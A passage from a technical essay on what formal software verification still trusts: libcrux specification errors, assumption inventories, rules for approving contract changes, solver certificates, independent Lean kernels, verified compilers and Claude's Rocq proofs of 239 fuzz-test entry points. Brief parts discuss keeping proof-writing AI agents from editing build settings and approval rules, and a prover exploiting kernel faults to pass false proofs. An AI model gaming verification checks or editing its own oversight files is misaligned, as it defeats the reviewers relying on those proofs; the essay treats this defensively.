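Next, the reviewer compares the specification with the published standard, looking closely at constants, missing steps and claimed limits. Some of the libcrux errors could be found without a cryptographer, by comparing neighbouring definitions. According to Symbolic Software, the library's lemmas about reading numbers of 1, 4, 10 and 12 bits state limits of 1, 4, 10 and 1 respectively. The conversion missing from the encryption specification is present in the decryption specification thirty lines below. The firm attributes three of the four specification and proof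 errors to copying a line and not finishing the edit.

The third step is to confirm that the proofs reach the solver, and the fourth is to compare the project's public claims with the build settings. libcrux failed the third step because it skipped slow modules, and the fourth because its status file was inaccurate.

### How AWS documents its verified cryptography

Kobeissi applied the same analysis to the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC. He found the same types of failure, so he sees the difference between the two projects in how they manage those failures. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon states that its proofs cover only portions of the library, runs them automatically on every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms.

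A presentation by Amazon Web Services (2024) has a table that lists, for each algorithm, the processors that the proof covers, the tools used and the time the proof takes. The row for ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve, for example, applies to Intel-compatible processors with certain instructions, so someone who runs the library on an ARM machine can see that it doesn't apply to them. That proof takes 703 seconds, which is short enough to repeat it for every change. A diagram of the process labels one part "Assumed".

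The comparison is about working practices and doesn't establish that Amazon's library has fewer bugs. Cryspen doesn't dispute the practices; the argument is over whether libcrux followed Cryspen's own rules. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that the company had started revising its documentation to be more precise.

Kobeissi proposes changes that would make the assumptions harder to break by accident. A project would publish a file listing the modules, properties and platforms with complete proofs. Its automatic build would flag slow proofs instead of skipping them, and a proof command run without the solver would fail instead of accepting everything.

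### An entry for `read`

A record of what has been proved needs a companion that records what has not. Here is how the header parser's developers might write the entry for `read`, using the accurate contract:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | The contract for `read` in the package of trusted system calls |
| Exact claim | If 0 ≤ c ≤ the buffer's length, the call returns n with −1 ≤ n ≤ c. If n > 0, the first n bytes of the buffer are the next n bytes of the stream, and the position advances by n. If n = 0 and c > 0, the stream has ended. If n = −1, an error occurred. |
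| Evidence | The Linux and POSIX manual pages for `read`, and tests on files, pipes and network connections that include short reads |
| Owner | A named developer who knows the operating system's interface |
| Affected proofs | `fetch_header`, the parser's main theorem, and any other proof that uses either |
| Review again if | The contract or the C code behind it changes, the parser moves to another operating system, or a second thread starts reading from the same connection |

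The last condition is needed because the contract promises the *next* n bytes of the stream. If another thread reads from the same connection between two calls, it takes some of those bytes, and the parser never sees them. The assumption would then be false for this program, even though neither the parser nor the contract had changed. An entry that states the exact claim gives the reviewer a chance to notice this, while one that just says "`read` works as documented" does not.

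The evidence field should distinguish kinds of evidence. The *Trust boundary and review guide* for Jolt, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs, uses "proven" for a theorem about exact instructions, "checked" for a comparison that a tool enforces, "tested" for selected examples and "trusted" for anything assumed. The claim about `read` remains "trusted" even though tests support it.

The guide also shows why the affected proofs need a separate field. Jolt has proofs about hand-written assembly code for arithmetic. A related product, Akita, uses the same number type with the assembly option turned off, so it runs ordinary Rust code that those proofs don't cover. A developer who saw only the shared type could easily assume the proofs covered Akita too. The Jolt project therefore asks for evidence that the released program reaches the proved instructions, and tells people not to shorten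 its claims to "fully verified".

Smaller projects can keep a simpler record. spec-to-rest's *TCB audit* lists the trusted parts of a verification tool on one page; they were previously spread across several research notes. When the developers moved most checks to a verified translator, the page recorded both the 250 or so lines of new trusted code the move required and the older code it replaced.

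### Which changes need a person's approval?

An assumption list goes out of date unless something forces people to update it. The build can regenerate the list for every proposed change and compare it with the approved copy. Dafny's `audit` command can make this comparison itself. If the lists match and verification succeeds, a change to a proof can be merged without anyone reading it. If the lists differ, the change waits for the assumption's owner to review it.

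Edits to an existing contract need a rule for deciding whether the project now trusts more than it did. Suppose a contract has precondition P and postcondition Q, and an edit replaces them with P′ and Q′. The edit adds no new trust if both of these hold for every input and result:

> If P′ holds, then P holds.
>
> If P′ and Q hold, then Q′ holds.

Changing n ≤ c to n = c in the contract for `read` fails the second test, because n = 10 and c = 16 satisfy the old guarantee but violate the new one. A solver could find that counterexample. Removing the guarantee about the buffer's contents passes both tests, because the new contract guarantees less.

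With that rule, the parser's developers could sort changes like this:

| Proposed change | Needs approval? |
|---|---|
| A new loop invariant, or a new lemma with a complete proof | No |
| A different proof of an existing lemma | No |
| The contract for `read` promises n = c | Yes, it rules out real outcomes |
| The contract for `read` no longer limits c | Yes, it now covers calls that may write past the buffer |
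| The contract for `read` promises less | No, though some proofs may stop working |
| The parser's own specification changes | Yes, the proof now means something different |
| The C code behind `read` changes | Yes, the contract may no longer describe it |
| The build skips a module, or uses a new verifier version | Yes |

The changes in two of these rows would not show up in a list of contracts. Replacing the C code leaves the contract the same, and skipping a module can make unproved claims look proved. So the approval rule has to protect certain files directly, including the build settings and the rule itself. An AI agent that writes proofs should not have permission to edit these files, just as lean-eval's solvers leave the challenge and settings alone.

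Reviewers can skip proof text because the verifier checks it, which saves them most of the reading. Skipping it is safer when a kernel checks the proofs. Dafny and Verus have no such kernel, so a bug in either might let a bad proof through. Skipping proofs also depends on the specification staying fixed, so a person must review any edit to it.

### Judging the entries

The listing commands cannot check whether an axiom is true, so the reviewer who approves it has to judge that and may be wrong. For example, Cryspen's unproved claim about removing final zeros looks obviously right but holds only for unsigned numbers.

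Statements written by people have the same problem when a model writes the proof. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues used Claude models to produce most of a Lean formalization of a cryptographic protocol. They warn that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match their paper or any implementation, and they wrote a separate audit document to help people compare them. Lean checked the proofs, but the comparison still requires a reader who understands both the protocol and Lean.

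Reviewers are less likely to judge each assumption carefully when the list is long. A complete inventory for AVX2 code verified with hax in early 2026 would have included up to 113 undefined operations, by Symbolic Software's count, and about forty axioms on processor instructions. If comparing each one with a manual took 20 minutes, the reviewer would need about 51 hours, not counting any assumptions specific to the program. Listing only the assumptions that a particular theorem uses, as Lean and Rocq do, can make the list much shorter.

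Grouping entries also makes a list easier to read, but it can hide errors. seL4's list is readable partly because a single entry covers 1,200 lines of boot code. Cryspen could similarly replace forty axioms with "the AVX2 model matches the processor", but that entry would hide the faulty multiplication. A grouped entry therefore needs the individual claims listed underneath, with someone responsible for having read each one.

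## How far can the trusted part be reduced?

Removing an assumption from a proof usually means accepting another. The seL4 proof, for instance, no longer relies on the C compiler but now relies on two solvers. The exchange is worthwhile if the new assumption is smaller or easier to test. Library models are a good place to start, since many of the faults in Verdi, Chapar and libcrux came from unverified code or unproved statements.

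### Definitions instead of axioms

Cryspen's developers described their AVX2 multiplication helper with about five unproved facts. They could instead have had F\* prove each fact from the helper's definition. The helper returned x times x, so F\* would have failed to prove that x times 0 is 0, which would have exposed the error at once.

Definitions are also safer in principle than axioms about an undefined name, which can make a consistent logic inconsistent. Defining a new function that always terminates can't do this, because the new name only abbreviates something the logic could already express.

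A definition can still misdescribe the hardware. If the developers had defined the helper as x times x and proved only that its result is never negative, F\* would have accepted the file. Definitions also take time to write, and solvers may slow down when they are given all of them. Developers can avoid the slowdown by proving the facts first and then hiding the definition.

This remedy suits operations whose result depends only on their arguments. The result of `read` also depends on what other programs have sent, so the header parser still needs a contract for `read`.

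For some programs, very few assumptions remain. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a Lean proof about the Rust code that decodes messages in Binder, a Linux mechanism for communication between programs. The proof still has one axiom, about `size_of`, the Rust function that returns the number of bytes a type occupies. The compiler determines that number for many types, so the source code alone isn't enough to establish it.

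If a library's source is available, developers can also prove its contracts. In November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services began a contest to verify the Rust standard library, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. Contestants use several tools, so a Verus user would still have to check that a contract proved with another tool means the same as the one in vstd.

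A proof can likewise replace the assumption that a model matches a program's code. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof about the rules that the Monad blockchain uses to make sure accounts can pay their fees. The developers began before anyone had written the program, so the proof at first covered only a model, but within weeks they found a bug in the design. They later proved that the C++ function that implements the checks is equivalent to the model.

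### Making `read` return ten bytes

Testing is cheaper than proof, and a single test can refute a false model. To test the contract for `read`, a developer can do the following:

1. Create a pipe, write ten known bytes into it and leave it open.
2. Call `read` on the pipe with a 16-byte buffer and a byte count of 16.
3. Compare the returned number and the buffer with what the contract promises.

The call returns 10. The model that always promises 16 bytes is therefore false, while the accurate contract passes if the first ten bytes of the buffer match those the developer wrote. A few more situations complete the test:

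| Situation | `read` returns | "Always 16 bytes" | Accurate contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with 100 bytes left | 16 | Holds | Holds |
| Open pipe holding 10 bytes | 10 | Fails | Holds |
| File with 5 bytes left | 5 | Fails | Holds |
| Empty pipe that the writer has closed | 0 | Fails | Holds |
| Invalid file number | −1 | Fails | Holds |

Choosing the right situations to test matters much more than running many tests. A developer who ran the first row a million times would see the false model pass every time. The manual page is the best guide to the other rows, because it lists when the call may return early.

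Random inputs work much better for pure calculations. The faulty multiplication helper gives the right product only if x is 0 or x equals y. That holds for 131,071 of the 4,294,967,296 pairs of 16-bit numbers, so a random test misses the error about once in 32,768 tries. Two random tests would both miss it about once in a billion. But the tests have to compare the model with a real processor, and libcrux's ARM bug shows that they must run on every kind of processor the library supports.

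The same method can connect a verified model to a whole program. Amazon's developers use it for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. They prove theorems about a Lean model of Cedar, then send large numbers of random requests to both the model and the Rust program that customers use, and investigate any difference. This takes less work than the equivalence proof for Monad but gives weaker assurance, because an untested request might produce different answers.

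FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, applies this idea to a checker. FlashProve produces cryptographic proofs that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the project has a slow checker with a correctness proof in Lean and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof. However, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, and it asks people to compare the Lean statements by hand.

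### Checks while the program runs

A developer can also check a contract every time the program calls the function. For `read`, a small wrapper could stop the program unless −1 ≤ n ≤ c. The proof could then rely on that part of the contract without trusting the operating system to respect it. But the wrapper can't check that the buffer holds the *next* n bytes of the stream, because it has no other copy of the stream to compare with.

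Some contracts allow a complete check. Suppose a program asks an outside library to divide a large whole number a by a positive number b. The library returns a quotient q and a remainder r, and the program tests whether:

> a = q × b + r, and 0 ≤ r < b

Only one pair of numbers passes this test for given a and b. The proof therefore needs no assumption about how the library divides, although a badly written library could still corrupt memory or never return. CompCert's developers likewise check the results of their register allocator instead of proving the allocator correct.

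Each check costs some time, and a failed one usually stops the program, which can take a service offline.

### Certificates from solvers

Checking results is also the main way to reduce the need to trust a solver. Along with the answer "unsatisfiable", the solver outputs a *certificate*, a record of its argument that a much simpler program can check.

One part of the proof of `octuple` requires that 8x never exceed 127. To prove it, the solver looks for a whole number x that satisfies both of these conditions:

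> x ≤ 15
>
> 8x ≥ 128

No such number exists. The certificate can be a single instruction to multiply the first line by 8 and compare the result with the second. The first line becomes 8x ≤ 120, and combining it with the second gives 128 ≤ 120, which is false. The solver may have tried many other steps first, but the checker only has to multiply and compare.

Checking a certificate would also have exposed the cvc5 bug that TBTL found. A certificate for the faulty shortcut would have had to rely on the fact that every variable in the sum is a bit. The formula didn't contain that fact, so a correct checker would have rejected the certificate.

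The user then trusts the checker instead of the solver's search. The user must still trust the verifier's translation into formulas, because the checker will accept a valid certificate even if the translation produced the wrong formula.

Coverage is the main practical limit. Solver developers have to make every rule, including shortcuts added for speed, produce a record that the checker understands. Lean's `bv_decide`, for example, covers problems about fixed-width binary numbers. Writing and checking the certificates also takes time, and a long search can produce a very large file.

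### A Dafny-style verifier inside Lean

Another option is to build the whole verifier inside a proof assistant, so that the kernel checks both the solver's reasoning and the step from program to verification conditions. A June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers describes several such tools. The `grind` tactic borrows methods from SMT solvers but produces ordinary Lean proofs. Velvet checks programs in the style of Dafny.

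Speed has been the main obstacle. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a small program that reads a number, stores it in two variables a and b, and n times doubles a and then subtracts b. Each repetition returns a to its original value, so a person can easily see that a equals the input at the end. But with Lean's default tactic framework, the time to prove this grew faster than the length of the program.

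Lean's developers responded with a new framework called SymM, which avoids copying shared parts of formulas and reuses work from one verification condition to the next. With SymM, the time for Erbsen's problem grew in proportion to the program's length, up to 1,000 repetitions.

Velvet used to be about three times slower than Dafny. After moving to SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. Velvet's developers measured these preliminary results themselves, and 27 benchmarks are weak evidence of how it would perform on a program the size of a messaging app. Still, the results weaken the argument that programmers must give up a kernel to get Dafny's speed.

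A Velvet user has to trust Lean's kernel and the formal description of how Velvet programs behave, instead of Z3 and a separate program that generates verification conditions.

### Several kernels instead of one

The Lean developers address kernel bugs by having other people write more kernels. Lean can export a proof as data, and any program that implements Lean's rules can check it. According to the presentation, disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone.

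The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs these programs on a shared set of tests, some with valid proofs and some with invalid ones. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda*" gives the results for nanoda, the Rust checker that comparator can use:

| Kind of test | Number | nanoda's result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof | 97 | Rejected all 97 |
| Valid proof | 150 | Accepted 148 |
| Either answer allowed | 30 | Answered 28, ran out of time on 2 |

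The Arena can't distinguish a proof that nanoda rejects from one that makes it fail in some other way. A program that crashed on every file would therefore match nanoda's score of 97 out of 97 on the invalid proofs. But nanoda also accepted all but two of the 148 valid proofs, which such a program could not do. Judging by their names, those two test unusual numbering in the file format.

A second check takes little computation. nanoda rechecked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 16 minutes with four threads and 5.9 gigabytes of memory. Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems, so few software projects would need longer. Writing another kernel and keeping it up to date as Lean changes takes more effort. Users also have to investigate disagreements, and the 30 tests with no required answer show that two checkers can differ without either accepting something false.

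Some of the tests are based on known bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's test "nested-unused-param" comes from the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". Of the 19 programs listed, 15 reject the invalid proof. The official kernel of Lean 4.28.0 accepts it, as does a program that, judging by its name, only reads the file. One program crashes and another declines the test. This is good evidence that the bug is gone from the current kernels. It doesn't show that the 15 programs would have caught the bug before it was made public, because their developers could have seen the test and fixed their code.

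The benefit of a second checker depends on how often both fail on the same proof. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. The chance that both accept is:

> Chance that the first accepts × chance that the second accepts, given that the first did

Suppose two checkers each accept one in 1,000 invalid proofs. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a given invalid proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If the second checker's developers copied code from the first, so that it accepts half of the invalid proofs that the first accepts, the chance is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. Several programs in the Arena have names, such as "still-nanoda" and "sokonanoda", that suggest a common origin, so 15 rejections may represent far fewer than 15 independent checks.

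Even the one-in-a-million figure applies only to proofs whose authors aren't trying to get past the checkers. An author who is trying to can discard every failed attempt and publish the one that passes. At 10,000 attempts a day, a blind search would find one about every 100 days. In July 2026, the Collatz proof got past Lean's kernel and an outdated nanoda by exploiting an unrelated fault in each.

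More kernels still help against such an author, who then has to defeat each of them. They help most if their developers work from Lean's rules instead of another kernel's code.

### Verified compilers

The strongest general way to reduce trust in the step from source to machine code is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it compiles. CompCert's users, for example, must trust the formal descriptions of C and the processor, plus a few unverified parts, but not the compiler's main translation steps.

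Verifying a compiler takes a lot of work. CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). A developer who adds an optimization must also extend the proof, so verified compilers tend to gain features slowly.

CakeML is a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml. It compiled itself inside the proof assistant HOL4, so its correctness theorem also covers the compiler's own machine code. CompCert has no such theorem, because an ordinary OCaml compiler produces its executable.

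Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan proved the correctness of a compiler from Dafny to CakeML and of a program that generates verification conditions, so a Dafny program can keep its proved properties all the way to machine code. Their tools handle loops, arrays and methods that call each other, but they support only part of Dafny, so most existing Dafny projects can't simply switch to them.

SampCert, a Lean library that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy, avoids Lean's compiler in a less demanding way. Its developers wrote their own tool to extract the program for use in an Amazon service. According to Lean's presentation, users trust this tool instead of the compiler. The exchange is reasonable if the tool is small enough to review, but the translation step is still part of the trusted base. On one of its main tasks, the extracted program runs more than twice as fast as a widely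 used alternative.

### Checking each translation

Developers can also keep an ordinary compiler and check what it produces each time. Suppose a compiler turns the three doublings in `octuple` into a single instruction that moves the bits of x three places to the left. A checking tool would have to prove this:

> For every x with −16 ≤ x < 16, moving the bits of x three places to the left gives 4x + 4x.

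If a compiler bug shifted the bits left by only two places, the check would fail at x = 1, where the instruction would give 4 instead of 8. Nobody has to prove anything about the compiler's other optimizations or about programs it hasn't been asked to compile.

seL4's developers used this method to remove the compiler and the linker from the trusted base. Their users still have to trust the tools that compare the two versions and the model of the processor's instructions. The check has to run again for every new binary, and it can fail on a correct one if the compiler has rearranged the code in a way that the tools can't follow.

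### Proofs about machine code

If a developer proves the machine code itself correct, it doesn't matter which compiler, if any, produced it. A researcher writing for zkSecurity has AI agents write assembly code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and prove it correct in Lean. The project has no C or Rust code. The idea goes back to a 2013 paper, but the labour of writing the proofs by hand had long put the researcher off. The code runs only on one family of processors and may be harder for people to maintain than C.

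Such a proof depends heavily on its description of each instruction. The Ethereum Foundation lists what users must trust in a related proof about SP1, a system that uses cryptography to show that a RISC-V program ran correctly. The list includes an official RISC-V model written in the Sail language, the tools that translate this model and SP1's rules into Lean, and the theorem statements with any axioms they use. A shared model gets more scrutiny than one written for a single project, but a mistake in it would affect every project that uses it.

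### Anthropic and Theorem's 239 proofs

Until recently, proofs about machine code took so much human work that they were limited to small programs. The 2026 essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* says seL4's verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

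The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software with random inputs. Each already had small test programs that pass data to the library and check whether it crashes. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs for 239 of them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, typically about 600,000 each, and Rocq checked them.

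EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property they establish. In simplified form:

> For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally in the modelled environment, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A fuzzer could have run each of these programs for years without covering all such inputs. Claude found a bug in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which ordinary fuzzing would rarely try. Another bug it found could make a decompression program write outside its allotted memory. РБК-Украина reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs, repaired the code and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions. A user who still runs an older version can't rely on those proofs.

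The proofs are about compiled programs, so the C compiler and linker are not part of the trusted base. The programs are also statically linked, so each executable contains the library functions it uses. A proof about the whole executable can therefore cover the machine code of those functions instead of assuming contracts for them.

The guarantee is narrower than full correctness. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. One of the reported bugs is a logical error that lets someone bypass a restriction on loading files, and a program with such an error could still exit normally every time. The 180 million lines are 900 times the length of seL4's original proof, but seL4's developers proved that their kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result for each line of code.

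The proofs still rely on assumptions about the processor and operating system. They apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs in a model of Linux, while most computers that use these libraries have Intel-compatible or ARM processors. Compiling the same C code for one of those processors produces a different binary, which the proofs do not cover.

The proofs also depend on Rocq being correct, and an AI model wrote everything Rocq checked. Seven months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq with tips from experts. Nothing suggests that any of the 239 proofs relies on such a bug, but nobody can read 180 million lines to make sure, so a second, independently written checker would be especially valuable.

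The model of Linux deserves the closest human review, because it has to describe what system calls can do. One of the reported bugs depends on the order in which a program performs operations on open files, so the details of those calls affect what Claude can prove. If the model let `read` return only complete results, a proof would not cover what a library does after a short read. The pipe that holds ten bytes would expose that mistake, as it does in the header parser's model.
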